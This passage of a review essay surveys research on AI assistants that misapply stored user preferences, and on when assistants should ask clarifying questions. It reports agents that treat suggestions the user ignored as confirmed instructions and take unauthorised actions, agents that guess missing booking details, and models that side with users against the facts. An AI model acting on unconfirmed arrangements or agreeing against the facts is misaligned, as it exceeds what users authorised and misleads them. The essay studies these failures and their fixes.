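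That verdict is debatable, because someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee may prefer no coffee to urn coffee. PairPref's notes often state preferences like this one, without any condition. In *The Memory Trap*'s terms, these notes are too broad, and a model that applies them at the counter is following them as written. The restaurant user's full note includes its condition, so an assistant might misapply it less often than these figures suggest. The short HabitusMem test is closer to that case because its memories did record the condition, but the two models tested gave opposite results.

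### How the scoring affects the figures

DeepSeek V4 Flash scored each written answer on how much it relied on the preference: 0 for not at all, 0.5 for implicitly and 1 for explicitly. It separately judged whether the answer suited the situation. A pair counts as right if the first answer scores at least 0.5, the second scores 0 and both suit their situations.

Lu and colleagues excluded pairs in which either answer hedged, for example by recommending one thing if the user is alone and another with company. They also excluded pairs with unusable outputs. Together, these exclusions removed between 6 and 18 percent of each model's pairs. The exclusions affect the scores but don't explain why the scores are low. If every excluded pair had counted as a success, Gemini 3.5 Flash would have risen from 18.3 to about 29 percent and Grok 4.6 from 3.6 to about 9 percent. If they had all counted as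 failures, Gemini would have fallen to about 16 percent. Even if the models had never used the preference in both situations in the excluded pairs, every model would still have done so in at least 62 percent of all pairs.

A hedged answer is bad when the situation is clear, but it can be reasonable when it isn't. A user who has just said that her wristband is nearly empty doesn't need advice for when it is full. Hiccups are weaker evidence that a friend can't handle spicy food, so "order it mild if your friend can't take the heat" seems a sensible reply. An assistant making a booking can't hedge, though, because it has to reserve one table or ask.

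The two tracks also treat partial use of a preference differently. Choosing the medium hot pot for the hiccuping companion counts as a success, but if a model wrote the same recommendation itself, the judge could decide that it relied implicitly on the user's taste for heat, and the pair would fail. Lu and colleagues warn against comparing success rates directly across the tracks. Also, no one checked the judge's ratings of written answers against human ratings. But the judge doesn't find the preference in every answer, since average scores for preference use fell from between 65 and 88 out of 100 to between 8 and 16 when the researchers removed the memories from the input.

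The selection scores have a different weakness, which is that models can be selective without seeing the preference. With the memories removed, five models still chose the preference-following reply in 30 to 40 percent of the situations where it fitted and only 2 to 3 percent of those where it didn't. That difference is more than half as large as the one with the memories present. A model can avoid recommending extra chillies for someone with hiccups without knowing the user's tastes. Adding the memories raised the rate of wrong use in these models to between 15 and 23 percent.

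Two human annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs and agreed on whether the preference applied in 99 percent of the situations. But the researchers had revised the situations in 107 of those pairs before this check, and the models had answered the original versions. The annotators confirmed the intended answer in all 93 unrevised pairs but gave the opposite of the original label in 16 of the revised ones. Where the preference was supposed to fit, both annotators accepted the preference-following reply in only 157 of the 200 pairs. Models chose that reply 71 to 79 percent of the time, so some of their apparent mistakes may be due to flaws in the replies.

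### Why a relevance filter doesn't help

Developers often try to prevent misuse by filtering out memories unrelated to the request. This can't work in PairPref. Lu and colleagues gave a classifier only the preference and the request, and it recommended using the preference for 99.4 percent of pairs. Without the situation, it had to give the same answer for both halves of a pair. A second classifier was given the situation but still labeled the preference relevant to both halves in 98.6 percent of pairs. That label wasn't wrong, because a taste for hot food is relevant to any question about what to order.

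The second classifier also produced a separate judgement of whether the preference should be applied. Its output was "yes" in 87.9 percent of the situations where the preference fitted and 25.2 percent of those where it didn't, a selectivity of 62.7 percentage points. That is close to Opus 5's score for choosing replies, although the classifier had no replies to compare.

An assistant could run this check first and remove the preference from the input whenever the answer is no. Lu and colleagues suggest an experiment along these lines but haven't run it. Their figures allow a rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Where the preference didn't fit, Astra's written answers had an average preference-use score of 67.4 with the memories and 11.3 without. With the check in front, the average would be about

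0.252 × 67.4 + 0.748 × 11.3 ≈ 25

When the preference did fit, the score would fall only from 78 to about 70. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the cases the classifier gets wrong may also be the ones in which Astra relies most on the preference.

Embedding similarity is an even weaker guide. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) sorts preferences into three groups: those an assistant should ignore for a given request, those that should support the answer alongside general suggestions, and those that should dominate it. Sorting by similarity alone was right 36 percent of the time, little better than chance among three options. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to. The similarity score is high because the preference and the request are both about music, even though the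 preference doesn't suit the request.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) includes 100 questions that exploit this weakness. Each touches on one of the user's interests without being about the user. For the restaurant user, such a question might be how architects reduce noise in dining rooms. GPT-4o mini scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding unnecessary personal references when it had no memory, and between 36.6 and 59.0 with four memory methods. In one of these systems, the retrieved memories were on average about 80 percent similar to the questions, so a stricter similarity threshold would have let most of the memories through.

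### Ignoring a preference altogether

In RPEval, the main test from Feng and colleagues, people and models sorted preferences into the same three groups. The table shows the percentage they sorted correctly.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |

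The models were usually good at recognising when a preference should dominate and bad at recognising when to ignore one, even though they were instructed to judge whether each preference applied. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Their results give this little support, since the smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, ignored preferences least often.

The task gets harder when there are several preferences to judge. Given up to eight at once, people judged all of them correctly in 73 percent of cases, while the models did so in 2 to 6 percent. An assistant with hundreds of notes faces this problem with every request, and one wrongly applied preference can spoil an answer that handles the others well.

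Feng and colleagues built a method, RP-Reasoner, that starts from how people phrase requests. If *i* is a possible intention, *q* the request and *m* the memories, then

P(*i* | *q*, *m*) ∝ P(*q* | *i*, *m*) · P(*i* | *m*)

The second-to-last factor is how likely this user would be to phrase the request this way if she had a given intention. Someone who wanted rhythmic music despite being about to sleep would probably say so, so a plain request for sleep music is evidence that she doesn't want that. The last factor is how likely she is to have that intention in the first place. In practice, a language model ranks the intentions on each factor, and the method picks the one with the best combined rank. When there were several preferences, the method raised the share of cases in which GPT-5 judged all of them correctly from 3 to 30 percent.

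This approach is promising for requests whose wording contains clues about the context. "Book dinner with J. Ortiz" contains almost none, so the method would also need to use the circumstances of the request as evidence.

Tests of complete memory systems show similar problems, but it is harder to tell how much of the trouble comes from poor judgement. Adding memory lowered overall scores on OP-Bench by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. The benchmark tests whether a system makes irrelevant personal references, agrees with the user against the facts, or gives similar answers to different questions. The comparison favours a model without memories, since it has none to misuse. More than half of the 1,700 items test for repetition, but some repetition is appropriate. For example, a vegetarian who asks about lunch and then about dinner should get vegetarian suggestions both times.

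The scope tasks in *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) are closer to the restaurant case. One describes a user who always takes the cheapest transport but is now travelling with tired parents, whose problems include knee pain. The assistant should suggest a direct or accessible route. With the entire conversation in its input, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 79 percent of these questions correctly and wrongly followed the preference in 17 percent. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 70 and 25 percent.

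With the memory system Mem0, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 28 percent, but it wrongly followed the preference in only 21 percent of cases. Most of its new errors must have been of another kind. The conversation mentions the changed circumstances before the final question, so the memory system may have failed to give them to the model. Low accuracy in a test like this doesn't always mean that a model misjudged when a preference applies.

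### What better instructions change

In PairPref, Lu and colleagues instructed models to distinguish whether a preference is true from whether it applies. This mostly made the models more reluctant to use preferences at all. Opus 5 chose the preference less often where it didn't fit (down from 11.5 to 3.6 percent), but also where it did (down from 76.4 to 67.6 percent), so its selectivity, the difference between the two rates, went from 64.9 to 64.0 points. Most of the other models gained a few points of selectivity, and only Grok 4.6 gained much more, rising from 17.7 to 30.6.

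The results for writing were mixed. GPT-6 Astra benefited most. The share of pairs in which it used the preference in both situations fell from 71.0 to 54.0 percent, and the share it got right rose from 17.9 to 26.8 percent. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro used the preference in both situations slightly more often than before.

Making the list of memories shorter helped even less. When Lu and colleagues cut it from 16 to 5, the share of pairs that the five models got right in the selection track changed by between −2.0 and +4.6 points, and four of the models used the preference in the wrong situation more often. Moving the memories into the user's message or the earlier dialogue didn't help either. So models probably don't fail because they overlook the situation among too many memories.

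Instructions made a much bigger difference in *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models apply a user's stylistic preferences in formal messages, such as a letter to a tax official about a discrepancy. Each of the ten invented users had five preferences, covering the persona, format, tone, markers such as emoji, and nickname the model should use. A preference for bold type might suit the tax letter, but a humorous tone wouldn't. One model signed "Rambo" on a message to an insurance agent. The table shows how often models applied a preference when they shouldn't have and when they should have, before and after being told to leave out inappropriate ones.

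| Model | Wrongly applied | Rightly applied | Wrongly applied, with instruction | Rightly applied, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro went from hardly distinguishing the two kinds of preference to distinguishing them well. It could evidently identify what suited a formal letter, but it didn't use this ability until someone instructed it to.

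Two differences between the tests probably explain why instructions helped so much more here. First, Yoon and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three annotators, who were also co-authors, agreed. A model that knows not to joke with officials can get many of these right, whereas PairPref requires a fresh inference for each pair. Second, a model can leave out a joke or an emoji without replacing it, but when it sets aside a preference for hand-poured coffee, it has to find something else to recommend.

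The restaurant booking is more like PairPref in both respects. There is no widely shared rule about what kind of restaurant suits old friends, and the assistant has to choose another restaurant if it rejects the quiet one.

General warnings can also suppress preferences that do apply. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate. This helped when a memory conflicted with firm evidence, but accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points on questions that called for a personal answer. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered its average accuracy across the benchmark by 10 to 28 points, depending on how it accessed the memories. Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in OP-Bench. The methods that most reduced needless personalization also tended to make models worse at recalling and using information about the user.

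### Remembering a preference and not acting on it

Models sometimes overuse what they remember and sometimes fail to use it when they should, so giving preferences less weight would not fix both mistakes. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that learns about a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

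They tested 1,000 preferences, a category that includes allergies and other health needs, with 16 systems. For each preference, one question asked whether the system remembered it ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). Another, in a separate session, presented a task that the preference should affect, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning the preference. The utilization rate is the share of remembered preferences that the system also acted on:

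utilization = (remembered and acted on) / (all remembered)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its input, acted on about two thirds of the preferences it remembered. GPT-4o mini acted on only 16.3 percent when it had the whole history and on 54.6 percent when Mem0 supplied its memories. The systems acted on the smallest share of remembered preferences in health, where failing to act on a pollen allergy can do more harm than recommending the wrong film. The next smallest share was in therapy and emotional life, although the systems remembered those preferences particularly well.

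These results seem to contradict PairPref, where models could hardly stop using a preference. Differences in how the models received the preference explain much of the conflict. The researchers retested 722 cases in which the Mem0 system had remembered a preference but not acted on it. Giving the model the original conversation fixed 30.7 percent of the failures, which suggests that the system hadn't retrieved the right passage in those cases. In another 53.0 percent, the model acted on the preference only when given a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy." In the remaining 16.2 percent, it failed even with that statement.

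A preference therefore seems to influence answers strongly when it is stated plainly, but often has little effect when it is buried in a conversation. PairPref uses plain statements, and so do the notes that most assistants write. This makes memory awkward to design, because a short note helps the assistant remember to act on an allergy but also encourages it to book quiet restaurants for friends.

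However, the test doesn't penalise using a preference where it doesn't apply, because the preference was supposed to matter in every task. A system passes if its answer takes more account of the preference than the same model's answer without memory. A system that always used every preference would therefore do very well, but it would fail every pair in PairPref. A fair test of judgement needs both situations where the preference applies and situations where it doesn't.

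### Why models choose better than they write

One explanation is that retrieved memories draw too much of a model's attention, the mechanism by which it weights earlier parts of its input when producing each new word. Hu and colleagues found that memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after adjusting for length. In RPEval, Feng, Gan and their co-authors examined one case in which a user who enjoys lively reunions asked for a gift for a cat, and found that words connected with parties became more probable in the reply.

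This is suggestive, but a single traced answer can't show how common the effect is, and a heavily weighted passage doesn't necessarily determine the answer. Lu and colleagues make the second point and suggest intervening on a model's internals to see whether misuse decreases. Attention also doesn't easily explain why the same model, given the same note, can set the preference aside when choosing a reply but not when writing one.

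Yoon and colleagues suggest that models misapply preferences because training rewards them for following preferences and gives them few examples of when to withhold one. They found that versions of a model with explicit reasoning applied more preferences, both appropriate and inappropriate. They take this and their other results as a sign that models raise or lower their use of all preferences together. But this may not hold for the strongest models, since in their data Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 applied appropriate preferences almost equally often, while Gemini applied inappropriate ones more than twice as often. So a model can apply fewer inappropriate preferences without applying many fewer appropriate ones, and training may well explain the difference. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same model with and without examples of withheld preferences.

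The third explanation is that a model choosing among replies is shown the option of setting the preference aside, whereas a model writing its own answer may never generate that option. It may instead treat the preference as a requirement and try to satisfy it, as Opus 5 did when it sent the coffee drinker to another shop. This explanation fits the evidence best. When Lu and colleagues asked a classifier directly whether a preference should apply, it separated the situations about as well as models choosing among replies did, even though it had no replies to choose from. In BenchPreS, a direct instruction was enough to change Gemini 3 Pro's letters.

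Yoon and colleagues also examined the written reasoning behind some successful answers, in which the models had listed the user's preferences, checked whether each one suited the recipient, and excluded the unsuitable ones before writing. With an instruction to be selective, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B became better than the ordinary version on both measures. Reasoning may therefore help when a model uses it to decide whether a preference applies, and do harm when it is used to find ways of satisfying the preference.

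Lu and colleagues propose a way to test the third explanation. A model would write two answers, one that follows the preference and one that doesn't, and then choose between them based on the situation. For the birthday dinner, the assistant would find a quiet restaurant and a lively one before deciding which to book. If it still booked the quiet one, the problem would be its judgement of the occasion, because it had already found a lively alternative.

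## Asking the user and agreeing on the situation

An assistant that has found both a quiet restaurant and a lively one can ask the user whether Ortiz is coming as a client, or show her both places. But she delegated the booking to save herself trouble, and an assistant that checks every assumption gives the work back to her. The assistant therefore needs a way to decide when a question is worth asking and to record correctly what her answer settled.

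### When a question is worth its cost

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) proposed a rule for software that can start an action without a command. His example was LookOut, a program for Microsoft's Outlook that could help a user add an appointment to her calendar when she opened a message that seemed to concern a meeting. Because she might not want this, LookOut weighed each outcome by its probability, as Horvitz's later interruption models did. Unlike those models, it could also ask the user, and comparing this option with acting and doing nothing gives two thresholds for the probability that she wants help. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, acts above the upper one, and asks in between. LookOut also used the length of a message to estimate how long the user would want to look at it before the program stepped in.

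The same rule works for a remembered preference. Suppose the restaurant user's notes also say that she puts dinners on her company card when she hosts clients. The assistant knows this condition and, from the work invitation in her calendar, estimates a 0.7 chance that Ortiz is coming as a client. If it wrongly applies the preference, she has to explain a private dinner to her accounts department, an inconvenience of 10. If it wrongly sets the preference aside, she pays for a business dinner herself and claims the money back, an inconvenience of 4. Answering a question is an inconvenience of 1.

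| Choice | What can go wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the preference | Ortiz isn't coming as a client | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Set it aside | Ortiz is coming as a client | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 |
| Ask | Nothing, if she knows the answer | 1 |

The assistant should ask the user. If it can't, it should set the preference aside, even though the preference probably applies, because wrongly using the company card is the worse mistake.

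Let *p* be the chance that the condition holds, *a* the cost of wrongly applying the preference, *s* the cost of wrongly setting it aside and *q* the cost of asking. Asking beats setting aside when *q* < *ps*, and it beats applying when *q* < (1 − *p*)*a*. So the assistant should ask when

*q*/*s* < *p* < 1 − *q*/*a*

which here means between 0.25 and 0.9. The range narrows as questions become more costly, and it disappears once *q* reaches *as*/(*a* + *s*), or about 2.9. For the choice of restaurant, with the earlier costs of $20 and $100 and a question costing $1, asking is best anywhere between 0.01 and 0.95. One answer about Ortiz would settle both the restaurant and the card, so the assistant should compare the cost of the question with what it saves on the two decisions together.

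The calculation assumes that the user can answer. If she and Ortiz haven't decided what kind of dinner it is, she may reply that she doesn't know yet. The assistant would then have lost 1 by asking and still face an expected loss of 2.8, so asking is worthwhile only if the chance of such a reply is below about 64 percent.

Sometimes it is better to act and let the user correct any mistake. Suppose the assistant uses the company card and tells her so, and changing it afterwards is a loss of 2. If she always notices the message, the expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than the loss from asking a question. But a mistake she misses is still a loss of 10, so acting first is better than asking only if she would notice the message more than five times in six.

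*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* builds this comparison into a method called REVOIR. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. Where users can correct the assistant, it also simulates acting now and receiving a correction. REVOIR asks the question only if asking has a higher net expected value than acting now.

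The researchers tested REVOIR on ADAPT, where an assistant prepares meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of a new user's preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half the preferences, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. The researchers had set the penalty for asking a question close to zero, so REVOIR must have asked fewer mainly by skipping questions it predicted would make almost no difference.

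In a separate test with ambiguous factual questions, the researchers compared users who could correct a wrong answer with users who couldn't. REVOIR was the only method that needed less clarification in total when corrections were possible. Ordinary reasoning didn't produce the same judgement in GPT-5.4-mini, which asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was raised above the low setting, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the request. However, language models played the users in these tests, so the results don't account for people overlooking messages or getting tired of replying.

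### How often agents ask

*iPrefBench*, which researchers at Ohio State University and Apple released in October 2026, counts the questions an agent asks and checks whether each was necessary. VitaBench 2.0's scores don't show either of these. The agent operates a simulated iPhone with 26 apps for one invented user, Jordan Avery, and receives a log of 3,051 past events. Each of the 130 tasks leaves out some details. If Avery wants a table at "my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the log shows which restaurant that is, but only Avery knows the time and the number of guests. Asking about the restaurant therefore counts as unnecessary, and not asking about the time counts as an omission.

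The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6 percent of the required actions but only 47.7 percent of the tasks, because a task succeeds only if every detail is also right. No agent asked for more than 44.3 percent of the details that only the user knew, and Gemini 3.7 Flash asked for 10.6 percent. Between 60 and 77 percent of the agents' requests were for something they needed, so even agents that seldom asked made some unnecessary requests.

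The researchers examined failed runs by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B to find out why. Sometimes the agent never treated a detail as something to decide. One agent booked a round trip for the dates the app had filled in, although the user hadn't given any. At other times the agent recognised that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. Qwen's written reasoning often raised the possibility of asking before it settled on a guess.

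Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the option the user normally preferred was unavailable. A fully booked restaurant forces the agent to reconsider, but an agent that doesn't know whether Ortiz is a client can complete the booking without asking. Knowing more about the user may make agents less likely to ask for details they need. As the researchers gave Qwen more of the log, the share of needed details it asked for fell from 33.6 to 21.2 percent. The log helped it avoid unnecessary questions, but perhaps also made it too ready to guess.

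Agents can ask far more questions when told to. The researchers added a phase before each task in which the agent had to identify what it couldn't determine from the log and ask the user about it.

| Model | Tasks completed | Needed details it asked for | Requests that were needed | Messages to the user per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Sonnet 5, asking first | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
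| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, asking first | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

Sonnet 5 sent about 1.1 more messages per task and its completion rate was 14.6 percentage points higher, so each additional completed task took nearly eight extra messages. Most people would accept that many messages to avoid flying on the wrong day, but not to get a slightly better playlist.

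### Asking once for many tasks

The burden a clarifying question puts on the user should be weighed against all the uses of its answer, which may include tasks the user hasn't thought of yet. That burden is the usual objection to asking, and the evidence partly supports it. BusyBody's users, for instance, were somewhat annoyed by its questions.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give the example of an airline seat preference. Suppose that asking about it costs 0.15 and that knowing it improves each flight booking by 0.05. An assistant that considers only the present booking will never ask, however many flights the user takes, because it loses 0.10 every time. If it asks once and remembers the answer, four bookings are worth 0.20 and the question has paid for itself. Their rule is

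value of asking = Σ (expected gain in each later task) − cost of asking

where the cost includes the user's effort and the risk of disclosing something private. The assistant estimates the gains by working through sample tasks with and without the preference, then weights them by how often it expects each kind of task. It can also defer a question, and it doesn't repeat one that the user has refused to answer.

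In a simulation with sequences of 20 tasks, 34.4 percent of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the answers could be reused in later tasks. A rule that looked at one task at a time acquired 5.1 percent of these preferences, while the new method acquired 80.3 percent. But asking about every unknown preference did worse than never asking. The objection therefore holds for an assistant that asks about everything, but it doesn't justify asking as rarely as the agents in iPrefBench do. The simulation computes the benefit of each answer exactly, which no real assistant can do, so the percentages show what selective asking could achieve under favourable conditions.

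Some answers are more reusable than others. If the assistant asks "Do you put client dinners on the company card?", it learns a conditional preference that it can use for years, as long as it records the condition. The answer to "Is Thursday's dinner business?" applies only to that evening. If the assistant stored it as "dinners with Ortiz are business" to avoid asking again, it would wrongly apply a fact about one dinner to every dinner with Ortiz. It would probably do better to ask each time, or to learn which signs in the calendar have matched the user's past answers.

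### Telling an agreement from a suggestion

Even a short exchange can leave it unclear what the user and the assistant have agreed. Suppose the user confirms that Thursday's dinner is business, and the assistant replies that it will put all dinners with Ortiz on the company card from now on. She then asks where she can park. She may have accepted the arrangement, or she may not have read that far. In dialogue research, "grounding" is the way people show each other that they have understood and accepted something. What they establish this way becomes their common ground.

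*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests whether agents keep track of what the user has agreed to. In one scenario, an assistant offers to turn down future sales pitches without consulting the user. In one version she agrees, and in another she changes the subject. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it only if she agreed, and should otherwise check with her. In a further version, she agrees, but only for certain situations, so the agent has to act when her condition holds and ask when it doesn't. This version is very close to a conditional preference.

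The researchers wrote 160 scenarios and placed them in histories of 18 sessions spanning several months. They scored the cases in pairs and gave an agent credit only if it handled both correctly, so an agent that always acted or always asked would score zero. The table gives the scores, out of 1, of the two stronger models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-Flash.

| What the model had | Accepted or ignored, Qwen | Accepted or ignored, DeepSeek | Inside or outside the limits, Qwen | Inside or outside the limits, DeepSeek |
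|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| The full history | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Mem0 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| MemOS | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| LangMem | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

These results are poor, even allowing for some debatable cases (human annotators' agreement on the right actions was 88 percent). All the models were small or fast versions, so the strongest current models might do better.

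Giving agents the full history, including every acceptance and every change of subject, didn't solve the problem. In 71 percent of the mistakes these agents made, the evidence they needed was available to them. Memory systems added other errors. Chen and colleagues examined the records of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the proposals that users had ignored but the agents had kept, 86 to 100 percent appeared as confirmed information or as facts about the user. In the earlier experiments on memory notes, the agent broadened something the user had said, whereas these records presented the agent's own suggestions back to it as the user's instructions.

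When the researchers gave Qwen a list of the assistant's proposals, it scored 0.09 at telling accepted proposals from ignored ones. Adding a note of whether the user had accepted each proposal raised that score to 0.34, and raised its score for respecting limits from 0.17 to 0.37. The researchers then built an add-on called Grounding Layer, which records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which words in the conversation support this. Before a consequential action, it checks this record and, if necessary, the original conversation. When Qwen used the LangMem memory system, adding Grounding Layer raised its score for telling accepted from ignored proposals from 0.21 to 0.51 and reduced the rate of unauthorised actions from 44 to 8 percent.

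Some of that improvement comes from the checking alone. The researchers compared Grounding Layer with a version that applied the same rules and consulted the same conversations but kept no ledger. With MemOS, the ledger raised DeepSeek's score for respecting limits from 0.37 to 0.57, but it made no significant difference for Qwen.

The test also has to treat acceptance as clearer than it usually is. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, users implicitly accepted 41.3 percent of the assistant's proposals and did not respond to 24.3 percent. Chen and colleagues found that agents treat these two cases much alike. A ledger that records only "accepted" wouldn't distinguish a user who said yes from one who went along because the proposal seemed harmless. The assistant should probably wait for an explicit yes before using the company card, but it can take the user's silence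 as consent to a table by the window and change the table if she objects.

### Letting the user see what the assistant assumes

The user could catch many of these errors if she could see what the assistant had recorded. Designers of context-aware systems made this case long before language-model agents existed. In *Intelligibility and Accountability*, Bellotti and Edwards (2001) argued that software can't reliably infer what people intend, so it should show its users what information it has, how it got it and what it is doing in response. Dourish similarly wanted systems to display their own state. Bellotti and Edwards also wanted people to remain accountable to one another when a system's actions affect others, as the assistant's actions affect Ortiz at the dinner.

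*Is Context-Aware Computing Taking Control Away from the User?* (Barkhuus and Dey, 2003) compared three arrangements: the user sets everything up herself, the system reports a change in the situation and lets her decide what to do, or the system acts on the change by itself. Participants felt less in control when the system did more, but they still preferred both context-aware options to setting everything up themselves. People will evidently give up some control for convenience, so an assistant can be acceptable without asking permission for everything. However, it must make its assumptions easy to find when something goes wrong.

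Several recent systems let users inspect and change these assumptions. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Contextify, a chat program that shows every message in the conversation on a map. In this paper, "context" means the model's input. The user can exclude a message, edit it or move a side topic into a separate branch. The software can also suggest these changes, but makes them only if the user approves. In one example, a job seeker edits out a false claim that he is "proficient in C++" so that the model doesn't base practice interview questions on it.

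In an exploratory study by Li and colleagues, six people used Contextify and ChatGPT for two short design tasks. They attributed their greater sense of control mainly to seeing what the model was working from, and less to being able to change it. Three would rather have left the organising to the software. One said constant suggestions would be disruptive, and another wanted to set a suggestion aside for later instead of accepting or rejecting it. Six people are too few to show how common each attitude is.

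*Contexty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the user a canvas of cards. Some cards hold a piece of a web page or document she has captured, with a short note on why it matters. Others come from automatic screenshots or from her chats. Each card includes the software's description of what she was doing, which she can correct. She can also regroup the cards when the software has grouped them wrongly.

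Twelve people used Contexty for their own projects, such as planning a trip, and also used a version without the canvas. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.58 with the canvas and 4.00 without it, and the AI's understanding of their task at 5.25 and 4.25. Participants also compared pairs of answers, one based partly on their captured notes and one not, and preferred the one that used the notes 78.1 percent of the time. They saw these pairs only when the two answers differed enough, so the result doesn't show how often the notes made a difference. The canvas also created work, because automatic screenshots filled it with irrelevant cards that had to be cleared away. One participant would rather have switched the screenshots off.

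A person's purposes are harder to represent than her documents because the same behaviour can serve several purposes. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried to infer people's long-term goals from screenshots of everyday computer use. Their system, Tempo, groups clicks into actions, actions into activities and activities into goals. It once took Sapkota's messages about research paperwork as a sign of wanting to build a professional community. Users can trace a goal to the screenshots behind it, then rewrite, merge, move or remove it. Tempo must respect those edits in all later inferences.

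Fourteen people ran Tempo for a week and then edited their goals in the laboratory. Of these, 93 percent thought the layered view made the system's reasoning clear enough, compared with 43 percent for a view that linked goals directly to screenshots. But several participants accepted goals without looking at the evidence, because the goals were flattering or felt true. Sapkota and colleagues compare this to the way people recognise themselves in vague personality descriptions. A user's approval is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially when the assistant's description of her is flattering.

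The week of observation came before the editing session, so the study doesn't show whether the edits improved later inferences. Binding edits can also become outdated. If the user corrects Ortiz's entry to "client" and the software must never alter it, the entry will remain "client" after the contract ends. The software could instead keep the user's correction but ask her about it again when new evidence conflicts with it.

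### Preferences that form during the exchange

Some of Tempo's users could see that a goal was wrong but couldn't say what should replace it. One said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself," and asked for a few alternatives to choose from. This is a problem for every method that assumes the user has the answer and only needs to be asked.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that people often form a preference only while dealing with the agent. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can state a price, but has no view on tread depth until somebody explains what it does. The paper's model of such users, CoPref, borrows three categories from economics. The agent can simply ask about *search* features, such as price. For *experience* features, the user has to see examples before she knows what she likes. For *credence* features, she needs an explanation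 because she lacks the knowledge to judge them.

In a study to check the model, 25 people imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, they could answer a question directly or first ask for examples or an explanation. Nobody answered all ten questions directly. Participants stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after an explanation. They differed in which features they needed help with. But the study counted any written preference as a success, so it doesn't show whether participants had formed a lasting preference or just felt they ought to write something.

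CoShop applies the model to recommendations of clothes, films and books. An agent talks to a simulated user for up to five turns, then recommends five items, and the user picks one. The user can judge the items only by the features she has learned to care about, so the agent can fail by not finding the right item or by leaving her unable to recognise it. With each of the five agents, the user picked the right item no more than 56 percent of the time in any field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item in 94.3 percent of cases when it had all the preferences at the start, but the user picked it in only 27.6 percent of cases after a conversation.

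The agents asked plenty of questions, typically six to ten, but almost never explained anything, although their instructions summarised the theory. They also described their examples too briefly. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones during the conversation, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent. Agents in iPrefBench failed mainly because they asked too little, but these results suggest that asking more isn't always enough. Questions help when the user already knows the answer, such as the number of guests, but do little when the user hasn't yet formed one.

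For the dinner with Ortiz, the assistant might do better to describe the two restaurants than to ask about the occasion. It could say that one has widely spaced tables where they could go through the contract, and that the other is loud and serves food to share. The user may realise only then that she would rather not discuss the contract that evening. If she chose the second restaurant, she would also be deciding what kind of dinner it is.

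CoShop doesn't quite test this. Each simulated user has a target item, the last one a real customer bought or rated highly, and her preferences are that item's features. She becomes aware of them during the conversation, but the conversation doesn't affect what they are. In the model, she also never changes her mind. If the restaurant user makes up her mind while comparing the two places, there was no correct answer beforehand for a benchmark to score against, and the order in which the assistant described them may have influenced her. A researcher would have to ask her afterwards whether she was still happy with her choice and whether a different description would have changed it.

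## Whether language-model agents answer the case against stored context

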